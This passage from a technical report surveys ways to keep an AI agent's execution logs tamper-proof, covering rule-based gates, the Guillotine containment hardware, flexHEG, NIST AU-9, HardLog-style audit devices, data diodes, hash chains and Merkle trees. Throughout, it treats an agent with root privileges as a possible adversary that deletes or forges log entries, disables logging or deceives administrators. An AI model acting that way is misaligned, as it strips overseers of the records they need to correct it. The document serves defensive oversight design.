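An enforcement point can apply fixed rules or consult a trained model. An advantage of fixed rules is that people can inspect them. Someone who reads the rule "this account may only append to this log" can tell what it permits. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for hardware to contain AI models, argues that current methods of explaining a model's decisions are fragile and that a model's own account of its reasoning may be inaccurate.

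Fixed rules also give repeatable results, whereas small changes of wording can alter a language model's response. An agent cannot get an exception to a fixed rule by arguing for one. In ZTAC, each request includes a written statement of its purpose, which the broker records and shows to human reviewers but never uses in its own decisions. A persuasive statement could still mislead a reviewer, and Commey excludes that case from the system's guarantees.

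The drawback of a fixed rule is that it applies regardless of context. A ban on deleting log entries blocks both an agent hiding a mistake and one removing a customer's password that was logged by accident. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only four of seven longer workflows, so its rules interfered with ordinary work.

A fixed rule can also be wrong, and it then repeats its mistake every time. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building it, and seven were confusions between names and files, the problem ZTAC was meant to solve. A short, repeatable rule at least makes such mistakes easier to find and correct.

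Fixed rules should ultimately determine whether a write to a protected record is allowed. The context these rules leave out usually concerns exceptions, which a person can decide through a separate procedure.

### Separating the proposal from the decision

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that run computer networks and IT systems. They recommend a "propose-commit split", in which the model proposes a change and an independent gate decides whether to carry it out. They express the gate as

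g(a, E, Π) = **1**{Π(a) = 1 ∧ I(x ⊕ a) = 1 ∧ Integrity(E) = 1}.

The symbol ∧ means "and". The result is 1, which permits the action, only if all three conditions hold. Otherwise it is 0, and the gate blocks the action.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a log |
|---|---|---|
| a | The proposed action | Delete entry 500 |
| E | The evidence: the agent's tool calls and their results | A message showing that an administrator approved the deletion |
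| Π(a) | Whether the access and change policy permits the action | 0, if the policy lets the agent only append |
| x | The present state of the system | A log with entries 1 to 1,000 |
| x ⊕ a | The state that the action would produce | The same log without entry 500 |
| I(x ⊕ a) | Whether that state satisfies the invariants, the conditions that must always hold | 0, if entry numbers must run without a gap |
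| Integrity(E) | Whether the evidence has a known source and is consistent | 0, if the agent could have written the approval itself |

All three conditions fail in this example, although one failure would be enough to block the deletion. Having all three helps when one of the rules is wrong. If someone mistakenly changed the policy to allow deletions and an administrator's approval was genuine, the gap in the numbering would still stop the deletion of entry 500.

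The same invariant would not stop the deletion of entry 1,000. The formula applies the invariants only to the state after the deletion, which looks complete, as does a hash chain that has lost its newest entries. A gate for logs should therefore also compare the new state with the old one and require that every existing entry remain unchanged.

Bilal and colleagues present their equations as a vocabulary for comparing systems, not as proofs about them. Even a gate that works perfectly enforces only the policies and invariants someone has written down. It can still fail if its information is out of date or the equipment does something other than what the gate approved.

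Another formula in the survey adds a requirement that an estimated risk score stay below a limit. A trained model could supply this score without weakening the fixed rules, because a low score cannot make up for a failed check. But the model could still do harm by refusing too much. For example, if an agent's wording led it to reject a log entry, the log would have no record of that action. A learned check may be reasonable for requests to change monitoring settings, but it should not decide which entries reach an execution log.

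### The case against shared processor cores

Even a well-designed gate depends on the processor that runs it. A modern processor has several cores, each of which can run a program. Programs that share a core also share parts such as its caches, which are small stores of recently used data. Because of this sharing, one program can often learn about another by timing its own operations, an indirect leak called a side channel.

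Zhou and colleagues argue that processors have become so complex that nobody can reliably reason about isolation within a core. They point to repeated failures of SGX, Intel's technology for keeping a program's data secret from the rest of the computer. One attack exposed all the data in the protected area, along with the key the processor used to prove its identity. Intel maintains that side channels cannot be eliminated, and it issues fixes as researchers discover new channels.

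Their alternative, core slicing, gives each customer of a cloud provider its own cores, memory and connections to devices. A manager on a separate core assigns these shares, and simple hardware registers, which software cannot alter once they are locked, keep each customer within its share. They built a prototype that isolates several copies of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design. They also built one on ordinary x86 processors to measure performance, but it lacks the security hardware.

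Zhou and colleagues found that Amazon and Microsoft already assign whole cores to most virtual machines, so giving each customer whole cores may reduce their flexibility only a little. In 1972, Anderson estimated that secure sharing might save the Air Force 20 to 40% of the cost of running its computers for classified data, partly by avoiding separate machines. An enforcement point for logs needs only a small computer, so this argument for sharing is now much weaker.

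Some side-channel attacks work even between separate cores, and Zhou and colleagues leave these to other methods. Side channels reveal data but don't change it, so they threaten a write restriction mainly when they expose a password or key that can lift it. An enforcement point that holds such a secret should run on separate hardware. A leak does much less damage if the enforcement point has no command for changing old entries and no secret that unlocks such a command.

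### Guillotine

Guillotine applies the same separation to AI. Mickens and colleagues propose a computer with two sets of processor cores. Model cores run the AI model, and hypervisor cores run the software that supervises it. Each set has its own memory, and the model cores have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. Hypervisor cores can pause a model core, inspect its memory and switch it off.

The model cannot directly access a disk, a network or even a graphics processor. To write to a disk, it places a request in a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. That core checks the request, accesses the disk if the request seems reasonable, and returns the result through the shared memory. The design also limits how often the model can signal the core, so the model cannot overwhelm it.

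The system has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to the physical destruction of the equipment. The supervising software can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. Relaxing it takes the votes of five of the seven administrators, while tightening it takes three. An AI that deceived four administrators still could not relax its own restrictions. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor cores lose contact, the system shuts down and disconnects its cables.

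Guillotine would make the hypervisor tamper-proof and ensure that every request passed through it. To meet Anderson's third requirement, the paper recommends keeping the hypervisor simple and proving mathematically that its code is correct. But the trusted parts also include a separate detector of bad behaviour, which might use a trained model. The paper does not specify which requests count as reasonable. For example, Guillotine would have let through the command that deleted PocketOS's database unless someone had written a rule against it.

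The design has not been built and would need new processors. Its authors concede that it would raise the cost of running a model and that proving software correct takes a great deal of work. They acknowledged in 2025 that they were planning for systems that did not yet exist. The design could also slow a model down, because graphics processors do most of the model's calculations and every request to them would go through a hypervisor core. The paper gives no measurements of this delay.

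### flexHEG

The talk *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) as a set of requirements for AI processors that can enforce rules about which computations may run. A secure processor checks the code and blocks anything the current rules do not allow. It could be on the same chip as the main processor, as long as the two remained isolated.

The proposal also divides authority between the owner of the hardware and a body that governs its use. The owner must be able to trust that the hardware will not spy on or alter the owner's data. The governing body can forbid certain computations, even against the owner's wishes, but only under rules it has disclosed.

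Dalrymple divides the design into six parts:

- an enclosure with sensors that detect attempts to open or interfere with it
- a mechanism that disables the processor when the sensors detect tampering
- the secure processor
- a way to receive signed rules, perhaps every ten minutes
- encrypted connections between processors
- a method for the secure processors to check a computation that runs across many machines

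Frequent updates would help in an emergency, but they would also let anyone who gained control of the update procedure lift a restriction. To reduce this risk, Dalrymple proposes requiring several parties to agree to updates and allowing updates that permanently rule out certain future rules. A governing body could use such an update to prevent any later rule from permitting the deletion of a log.

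Dalrymple reports no working device in the talk and says some of the six problems remain unsolved. Protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks is the most doubtful. He is more confident about software, and cites a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that people can build programs with no exploitable flaws. Proofs that a program has no such flaws assume that the processor works as described, and Zhou and colleagues doubt this assumption for programs that share a core.

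After a physical attack, a flexHEG processor should stop working and make its data permanently unreadable. This is sensible for secret weights if their owner has another copy. But if the processor holds the only copy of an execution log, making the data unreadable would cause the loss that a write restriction is meant to prevent.

### What NIST's control AU-9 requires

Organisations can follow an existing standard without waiting for new processors. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of security measures for US government systems, and many companies use it too. Its control AU-9 covers protecting audit information, which includes log entries, logging settings and reports, according to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* and its companion page on the main control. AU-9 therefore applies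 to execution logs and some oversight records, but not to weights.

The basic control requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. It applies at all three NIST security levels (low, moderate and high). The 2020 edition also requires organisations to alert named people or roles when they detect a violation, according to Open Security Architecture's summary of the changes.

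Seven enhancements add stricter measures. AU-9(1) calls for writing audit trails to hardware-enforced, write-once media. Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs qualify, according to the guidance reproduced on myctrl.tools. Tape cartridges and USB drives with a write-protect switch do not, because someone can move the switch back. By this standard, the plastic ring on IBM's old tape reels provided write protection but not write-once storage.

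AU-9(2) requires a copy of the records on a physically separate system or component, so that an attacker who takes over the monitored system does not also control its records. NIST includes this enhancement at the high security level but does not require AU-9(1) at any level. Aerospace Corporation's *Protection of Audit Information* explains that AU-9(7) calls for the component storing the records to run a different operating system from the monitored system. A flaw in one operating system would then be less likely to expose both machines.

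AU-9(2) is the most useful of these enhancements to start with when an agent has root privileges, because it moves the records off the agent's machine at moderate cost. However, NIST lets each organisation decide how often to copy the records. In the running example, a daily copy could leave up to 172.8 million entries that the agent could still alter. AU-9(1) has a similar gap because it does not cover records that have not yet entered the audit trail.

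## Getting log entries out of the agent's reach in time

The exposure window is the time before a log entry is out of the agent's reach. Its length depends mainly on whether the system secures the entry before letting the event proceed.

With synchronous protection, an event such as a file deletion does not start until the log entry recording it is out of the agent's reach. With asynchronous protection, the event goes ahead at once, and the system collects entries in memory and sends them later in batches.

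The exposure window is zero for an entry protected synchronously, because the entry is safe before the event occurs. For an asynchronous entry, the window is the time spent waiting in memory plus the time the transfer takes. The number of entries an agent could still change at any moment is

entries exposed = entries per second × exposure window in seconds.

In the running example, a window of 15 milliseconds exposes 2,000 × 0.015 = 30 entries, and a window of 10 seconds exposes 20,000.

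### What waiting costs

Synchronous protection is slow because every write to a storage device has a fixed set-up time, however little data it carries. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) measured this over USB 3.0 and over PCIe 3.0, which connects fast drives to a computer's processor. Each write was 512 bytes, the size of one entry in the running example.

| Connection | Time for one write | Single writes per second | The same data in 1 MB batches |
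|---|---|---|---|
| USB 3.0 | 90.4 microseconds | About 12,000 | About 489,000 entries per second |
| PCIe 3.0 | 19.4 microseconds | About 54,000 | About 4.2 million entries per second |

A machine that makes 100,000 entries a second could not store them one at a time over either connection, because each second of activity would need 8.3 seconds of writing over USB or 1.9 seconds over PCIe. Both connections would keep up easily if the machine wrote entries in batches. Ahmad and colleagues note that modern machines can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second, and that existing logging systems therefore hold entries back, often for tens of seconds.

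The running example is easier because its 2,000 entries a second would occupy a USB connection for a sixth of the time and a PCIe connection for about 4%. The machine could store every entry synchronously, although programs would pause briefly at every logged event.

Tool calls are rarer still. Together, the coding agents in the BeyondTrust research asked to run about one command every two seconds. At that rate, 90-microsecond writes would take up less than 0.005% of the time. Speed is therefore a poor reason to delay storing a record of tool calls, and the trade-off matters mainly for logs of system calls.

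| Exposure window | Entries exposed at 100,000 a second | In the running example | At one tool call every two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 | 30 | Usually none |
| 1 millisecond | 100 | 2 | Usually none |

### How HardLog works

Ahmad, Lee and Marcus Peinado designed HardLog at Microsoft Research and Purdue University to combine the two kinds of protection. It protects entries synchronously before the few events most likely to give an attacker control, and asynchronously otherwise. It sends the entries to an audit device, a small separate computer with its own storage that plugs into the monitored machine.

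1. A program makes a system call that the logging rules cover. The kernel pauses the program and puts an entry in a buffer, a reserved area of the machine's memory.
2. The kernel looks up the call in a fixed list of critical events.
3. If the call is critical, the kernel sends the whole buffer to the audit device, including earlier entries that were still waiting. The program resumes only after the device confirms that it has received them.
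4. If the call is not critical, the program resumes at once. A high-priority task in the kernel sends the entry within a fixed time limit.
5. The device adds the entries to the end of the log in its own storage.

The list has 11 critical system calls, which start programs, let one program control another, or change permissions. Another 33 calls are logged but non-critical, such as those that read files or send data over a network. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 11 because earlier studies had found that attackers mostly use such calls to run their code with high privileges. The critical calls are also infrequent. Seven of the eight programs in the performance tests made fewer than 20 a second, and the eighth averaged 73.

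The device makes its log append-only by keeping a counter of the next free position. The counter only goes up, and the monitored machine has no command for writing to an earlier position. Only an administrator can delete old entries and reset the counter. Before the device is used, the administrator stores cryptographic keys on it so that each can verify the other's identity. Deletion commands travel through the monitored machine over an encrypted connection, so a compromised machine can block them but cannot forge them.

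In HardLog, "synchronous" means that entries have reached the device's memory. The device confirms receipt at that point, without waiting to write them to its drive, which it does shortly afterwards. If someone cuts the main supply, the device needs about a second of backup power to finish writing. The researchers suggest a capacitor for this. Their prototype had its own power supply, separate from the monitored machine's.

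### The 15-millisecond limit and the 6.3% slowdown

The longest delay for a non-critical entry is

d = 2t + c,

where t is the longest time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is a small constant for interrupting other work. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after the kernel has started sending a full buffer. The entry has to wait for that transfer and then for its own. Sending a 1 MB buffer took the prototype about 6 milliseconds, so the formula gives 12 milliseconds plus c.

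An ordinary program could break this limit by keeping the processor busy. HardLog therefore gives the sending task the highest priority, blocks most interruptions while it runs, and reserves part of the processor's cache for it. To test these measures, Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads, each making 10,000 very short system calls as fast as possible. The longest delay in 1,000 repetitions was under 15 milliseconds. It rose to 83 milliseconds with a 10 MB buffer. A larger buffer therefore leaves more entries exposed, although it makes programs faster.

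The prototype device was a ROCKPro64, a small computer board for developers, with a 250 GB solid-state drive. It cost $120 at retail and connected by USB 3.0 to a Linux desktop with a six-core Intel processor. The test programs were the Firefox browser, the scientific software GNU Octave, the web server NGINX, three databases (Redis, memcached and SQLite), the compression program 7-Zip and the encryption software OpenSSL.

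These programs ran 6.3% slower on average (geometric mean) with HardLog than with no logging. Linux's standard logging system, auditd, slowed them by 9.5% and did not protect its entries. Most of HardLog's slowdown therefore probably comes from creating entries, which any logging system has to do. The slowdown varied widely between programs, and Redis, which produced 313,000 entries a second, ran 48% slower. The running example produces less than a hundredth as many entries, so it is unlikely to slow down that much.

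Storage space would be a bigger problem. Ahmad and colleagues expected an office machine to produce up to a gigabyte of logs a day, so a 64 GB device would last for months. The running example would fill 64 GB in about 17 hours, and the prototype's 250 GB in less than three days. An administrator would have to collect entries at least daily. The prototype took 26 seconds to find, compress and return one gibibyte of logs to the monitored machine, so a day's entries would take about 36 minutes, plus the time to send them on.

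HardLog remains a research prototype. Its published code, *Hardlog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022), became a read-only archive in August 2025.

### An agent that already has root privileges

HardLog's threat model describes a remote attacker who starts with an ordinary account and exploits a flaw to take over the operating system. The model assumes that the kernel records events correctly until the takeover and that the device's encryption holds. It excludes physical attacks on the device. It also does not trust entries made after the takeover, because someone who controls the kernel can omit or invent events, and the device would preserve the invented entries along with the true ones.

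The 15-millisecond limit is adequate against this attacker. Ahmad and colleagues found that real attacks often took hundreds of milliseconds to gain control, and by then nearly all the evidence would have left the machine.

The agent in the running example has root privileges from its first command without having to take anything over, so strictly speaking, HardLog guarantees nothing about the log of its actions. In practice, the kernel keeps recording correctly until the agent changes it, and the device keeps whatever it received before then. Starting a program is a critical event, so if the agent runs a new program that interferes with logging, the entry for starting it reaches the device before the program runs. Later entries may be missing or false, but an investigator can see what led up to the interference.

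A model also needs time, often a second or more, to read the result of one command and write the next. With a 15-millisecond window, entries about one command will normally be safe before the next begins, while a 10-second window may leave entries about several commands exposed. The short window also helps within a single command, because a command can start a script that carries out thousands of operations at the machine's full speed.

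Agents may need a different list of critical events. HardLog treats deleting or renaming a file as non-critical, so a file can disappear up to 15 milliseconds before the entry about it is safe. This makes sense for intruders, who rarely gain control of a machine by deleting a file. With an agent, the deletion may be the harm that an investigator most needs to explain. An organisation could add deletions to the critical list. Each deletion would then cause a pause, noticeable mainly in programs that create and remove many temporary files.

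### Shorter windows after HardLog

Peinado and Ahmad, with other researchers, concluded that 15 milliseconds was too long. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee et al., 2023), they found that a simple attack on their test machine could tamper with entries in about 5 milliseconds. They also compared 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel with seven common sets of logging rules. Even the best set, which HardLog also used, recorded an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack.

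OmniLog records every system call and protects each entry synchronously. It is fast enough to do this because it first copies the entry to protected memory and writes it to a drive later. The memory belongs to a security monitor, a small program with more authority over the processor than the operating system has. On an ordinary PC, the monitor runs as part of the hypervisor, and creating and protecting a short entry took about 5,300 processor cycles, or roughly one microsecond, compared with 19.4 microseconds for a single write over PCIe.

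OmniLog also makes entries five to six times smaller by leaving out text that software can reconstruct later. It slowed eight programs by an average of 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on a PC. Auditd slowed the same programs by about 29% when it recorded every system call. The prototypes cannot yet send their logs to an administrator. A working system would need to do this because the machine halts when the log drive is full.

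*The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports larger slowdowns when OmniLog's method is applied to programs that produce many entries. Redis ran 52.6% slower, compared with 6.4% when entries were created but not protected. The tests included application and network logs as well as system calls, and produced about 80,000 to 100,000 entries a second. These results are compatible with OmniLog's low average, which came partly from programs that make few system calls and so may not apply to a busy server.

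HitchHiker, built by Zhang and colleagues, returns to asynchronous protection but with a much shorter window. Entries collect in ordinary memory, and every millisecond, or as often as every 0.1 milliseconds, the system removes the operating system's permission to use that memory. Changing permissions on 64 kilobytes takes about 4,500 processor cycles, compared with about 400,000 for copying the same amount. The average slowdown was under 6%.

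Zhang and colleagues compared windows by running a fast attack 50 times. Each run generated 1,407 log entries, and the attack tried to erase as many as possible.

| Protection interval | Average entries lost | Most entries lost in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds, as in HardLog | 618 | All 1,407 |
| 1 millisecond | 16 | 35 |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 2 | 7 |

At the two shorter intervals, every lost entry came from the attack's final step, so an investigator could still see how the attacker had gained control. The 15-millisecond result probably understates HardLog's protection, because the test changed only the timer and did not reproduce HardLog's synchronous handling of critical events.

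In the running example, cutting the window from 15 milliseconds to 1 reduces the exposed entries from 30 to 2. But OmniLog and HitchHiker still depend on the virtual machine's kernel to create the entries, and HitchHiker also depends on that kernel to set the timer. A shorter window protects accurate entries sooner, but an agent with root privileges could still stop the kernel from creating them.

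### When entries arrive faster than the system can store them

Entries can also disappear without any tampering. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found that several logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load because they discarded entries when their buffers filled.

HardLog, OmniLog and HitchHiker pause programs in this situation until space is free. This preserves the evidence, but a program that makes too many entries can slow or stop the whole machine. Ahmad and colleagues suggest limiting how many logged events each program may cause per second, based on its normal behaviour. Pausing is the better choice for an agent's execution log, because most agents can wait and an investigator cannot recover entries that the system never stored.

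Zhao and colleagues argue that systems like HardLog and OmniLog slow programs too much and need special hardware that is impractical in the cloud. Their system, Nitro, needs only an ordinary Linux kernel and lost almost no entries in their tests. But it is only tamper-evident, so an investigator could detect tampering but not recover the original entries. The hardware objection is fair for HardLog, which needs a separate device, but applies less to OmniLog, which uses features that many processors already have. A cloud customer would still need the provider to install OmniLog's security monitor.

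### Remote log collectors

A separate log machine that receives entries over a network is often called a remote log collector. It needs no special hardware, and many organisations already have one.

The speed of synchronous protection over a network depends on the round trip, the time it takes for a message to reach the collector and a confirmation to return. If the round trip within a data centre takes 0.5 milliseconds, a program that waits for each confirmation could send at most 2,000 entries a second, exactly the rate in the running example. A 50-millisecond round trip over the internet would allow only 20 a second. Either rate would be fast enough for tool calls.

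Asynchronous collectors have no such limit, but they can lose entries, depending on the network protocol. Some logging software uses UDP, which sends each message without checking whether it arrived. If the network loses a message, neither machine detects the loss. TCP resends lost data, but a broken connection can still lose entries that the sending program had treated as delivered. The sender should therefore keep each entry until the collector confirms that the entry is stored.

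When the connection fails, unsent entries pile up on the sender. If the queue is inside the virtual machine, a one-minute failure in the running example leaves 120,000 entries within the agent's reach. A queue on the physical host avoids this. A one-terabyte drive there could hold about 11 days of entries, so the agent could keep working through most network failures. Without such a queue, the system should stop the agent until the connection returns.

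An agent with root privileges can also stop its machine from sending entries. The collector cannot prevent this, but it can alert people when entries stop arriving. Idle machines should send a short message at regular intervals so the collector can distinguish them from disconnected ones.

When a log collector is full, it must either reject new entries or delete old ones. Many logging systems delete the oldest entries by default, which would let an agent delete evidence by generating many new entries. A collector for execution logs should reject new entries instead, and warn its administrators well before it fills up.

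### One-way network links

A data diode is a network link that can carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no return fibre. If the diode points from the agent's machine to the collector, the agent's machine can send entries but never receives a reply, so it cannot log in to the collector or use any other service that needs a two-way exchange. A badly formed entry could still trigger a flaw in the receiving program, so that program should be short and simple.

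Because the collector sends no reply, strictly synchronous protection is also impossible. The sender can transmit an entry before allowing the event, but it cannot confirm that the collector stored it. To compensate, senders can transmit each entry more than once and number the entries so that the collector can detect gaps.

If a link loses one message in a million, the collector in the running example would miss about 173 of the 172.8 million entries sent each day. If the sender transmitted every entry twice and the losses were independent, both copies of an entry would be lost only about once in 16 years. But real losses often come in bursts, so copies sent one after the other may be lost together. Sending the second copy a few seconds later helps with short bursts, but the queue holding it should be out of the agent's reach.

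If the link fails completely or the collector runs out of space, the sender keeps transmitting and the entries are lost. Only the collector can detect either problem, and it has to alert people by another path. An organisation that uses a diode should therefore keep entries queued on the physical host for at least as long as its staff need to respond.

### Write-once disks

A write-once disk can be attached directly to the machine that makes the log entries. Ahmad and colleagues tested two commercial products, a USB 2.0 drive and a memory card. The drive took 128 milliseconds to store 1 MB and the card took 24, compared with about 6 for HardLog's device. Both were fast enough for the running example, which produces about 1 MB a second.

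Capacity is a tighter limit, as it is for Blu-ray discs. The running example would fill the 32 GB USB drive in less than nine hours. At the rate of the developer's transcripts in *Soei*, the same drive would take about 175 years to fill. Write-once disks are therefore practical for recording what agents were told and which commands they issued, but usually not for recording every system call.

These disks are also hard to manage remotely. To read one over the network, an administrator has to go through the operating system of the attached machine, which the agent may control. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the administrator then has no proof that the entries came from the disk. Connecting the disk to the physical host or to a remote collector solves this problem.

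| Method | If the connection fails | If storage fills |
|---|---|---|
| HardLog's device | Critical events wait, and other logged events wait too once the buffer is full | The device refuses new entries and signals the machine to pause programs |
| Remote collector | Entries wait on the sender, and the window grows until the connection returns | The collector refuses new entries or deletes old ones, depending on its settings |
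| Data diode | The sender continues and entries are lost, unless a queue still holds them | The same |
| Write-once disk | Writes fail, and the logging software must pause programs or hold the entries | The disk accepts nothing more until someone replaces it |

### Governed MCP and the cost of storing tool calls

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an agent system that postponed safe storage to save time. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Son built an experimental operating system whose kernel checks each tool call before it runs. Son assumes the agent is the attacker and runs it in a sandbox with no access to the kernel's memory.

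After each decision, the kernel adds a record to a 4 MB buffer in its own memory and links it by hash to the previous one. The buffer holds about 30,000 records. Once it is full, the system moves the oldest records to disk the next time it saves its state. Records are therefore exposed to the agent only very briefly, as long as the sandbox and the kernel are not compromised. However, at one tool call every two seconds, the buffer would take almost 17 hours to fill, and a power cut could erase everything in it.

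A restart also begins a new hash chain that isn't linked to the old one. Son considered linking them by writing the latest hash to disk at every decision, but put this off because each write would take about a millisecond.

The delay is long compared with the 11.3 microseconds that the fixed checks and the audit record take together. But a language model also checks many calls. That check took 358 milliseconds in one configuration, so an extra millisecond would lengthen such a call by about 0.3%. Son's example settings limit each agent to one shell command a second, so even without the model's check, the writes would take up only a thousandth of the time. For most agents, a log that survives a restart is worth the delay.

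Saving only the hash would help show that records were missing, but recovering them would require saving the records too. Each record is roughly 140 bytes, so it would fit with its hash in a single 512-byte block, and writing both should take little longer than writing the hash alone.

Son's design requires a special operating system, but an agent on an ordinary virtual machine can have similar protection if its model runs elsewhere. Each command then reaches the virtual machine over a network, inside the model's reply. A gateway on the physical host could send the reply to a log machine, wait for confirmation, and only then deliver it to the harness. Even a 50-millisecond round trip would be short compared with the time the model takes to write the reply. The entry would be stored out of the agent's reach before the command arrived, so the agent could not alter it. The gateway would record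 only the model's replies, not what the commands did when they ran, so the virtual machine would still need a system-call log with as short an exposure window as practical.

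## Detecting altered and missing entries

A log machine keeps entries out of the agent's reach, but it has administrators of its own, and an investigator may see only a copy of the log, months later. Hashes let the investigator check that copy for changes. The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the formula uses a fixed value, usually zeros, in its place.

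### A chain of three entries

Suppose an agent reads a settings file, deletes a backup and sends a report. Someone later changes "Delete" to "Read" in the second log entry. The table uses invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash calculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read settings.txt | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2. Delete backup.db, changed to "Read backup.db" | 9a07 | d352 |
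| 3. Send report.pdf | 71fb | 0be8 |

If the editor leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets d352 instead of 9a07. If the editor also replaces 9a07 with d352, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the logging program calculated 71fb from 9a07. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every later hash as well.

The chain by itself does not reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log, here entry 3. It also does not stop someone who can write to the whole log from recalculating the whole chain, because the formula contains no secret. Once 0be8 has replaced 71fb, every link matches again. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second could recalculate a full day of the running example's log in about a minute and a half.

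### Keys that the machine erases

A message authentication code (MAC) is a hash that also depends on a secret key, so nobody can recalculate it without the key. But the machine that writes the entries needs the key, so anyone who takes over that machine can use the key to forge the whole log.

The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed replacing the key after each period and erasing the old one. A later intruder then finds only the current key. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a version that replaces the key after every entry. Without the labels that their full formulas include, it works like this:

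Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Dⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Dⱼ is the encrypted content of entry j, and Yⱼ is an ordinary hash chain. Aⱼ is the key for entry j, and Zⱼ is the code that the machine stores with the entry. The third line produces the next key, and the machine then erases Aⱼ. Nobody has a practical way to work back from a hash to its input.

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 500 and finds the key A₅₀₁. The intruder can use it to calculate all later keys and forge any later entry. But A₅₀₀ is gone, so the intruder cannot produce a valid code for a changed version of entry 500 or any earlier entry. A trusted machine that received A₀ when the log began can calculate every key in order and check every code. A match proves that the entries made before the takeover are unaltered and in their original order.

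Erasing keys gives weaker protection against deletion of the log's final entries. An intruder can delete everything after entry 400, because the code stored with entry 400 is still valid. The intruder cannot continue the log from there, however, because key A₄₀₁ has also been erased. Schneier and Kelsey therefore require a closing entry, and the trusted machine treats any finished log without one as suspect. A log still in use has no closing entry, so a shortened copy can pass the check. The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* includes detecting such deletions in its security requirements.

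The method also prevents an intruder from reading earlier entries, because each entry's encryption key comes from its authentication key. This is useful for agents' transcripts, which sometimes contain passwords. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), the journal version of the paper, reports that the whole method requires little computation.

None of this protects entries written after a takeover. Kelsey repeated the point on a mailing list, where Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*, quotes him as saying that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". The agent in the running example has root privileges, so it could immediately read the current key from the virtual machine's memory. The keys should therefore be kept on the physical host. Replacing them there still helps if somebody later breaks into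 the host.

Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer should send its entries there. Erased keys are most useful when that connection fails, for example to protect entries queuing on the host. In the running example, a key that changes once a minute leaves up to 120,000 entries open to forgery. Changing the key with every entry reduces that to at most one.

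### Merkle trees

Confirming a single entry in a hash chain requires checking the whole chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes for the paper's prototype.

It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure with these formulas:

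leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If a, b, c and d are the leaves for four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
          R₄
        /    \
      ab      cd
     /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d
```

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To check entry 2, an investigator needs the entry, the root R₄ and two hashes from the logger, a and cd. The investigator calculates b from the entry, then ab from a and b, then a root from ab and cd. If the result equals R₄, the log with that root contains the entry at position 2.

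A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. When the log had three entries, its root was R₃ = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ c). The logger supplies ab, c and d. The investigator calculates R₃ from ab and c, and then R₄ from all three hashes. If both match the roots received earlier, nobody changed, removed or reordered the first three entries when adding the fourth.

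Each extra hash doubles the number of entries an inclusion proof can cover, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For one million entries, that is at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

| Log | Entries | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small log | 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| A larger log | 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| The running example after a day | 172.8 million | 28 | 896 bytes |
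| The running example after a year | 63 billion | 36 | 1,152 bytes |

Building the tree takes more computing time than checking it. Crosby and Wallach's system logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, slightly fewer than the running example's 2,000. It spent most of its time signing a new root for every event, and its speed rose to 10,500 events a second when other hardware made the signatures. Signing only one root a second would also remove most of the work, but would leave the newest entries unsigned for up to a second.

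Both proofs assume that the investigator has the right root. A dishonest logger could keep two versions of the log and give a customer the root of one and an auditor the root of the other. Each version would pass every test on its own. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the programs that submit events therefore pass each signed root to auditors immediately, and the auditors compare the roots they receive. At least one auditor must be honest. Somebody also has to request the proofs, because a logger can alter an entry undetected if nobody ever checks it.

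### Witnesses

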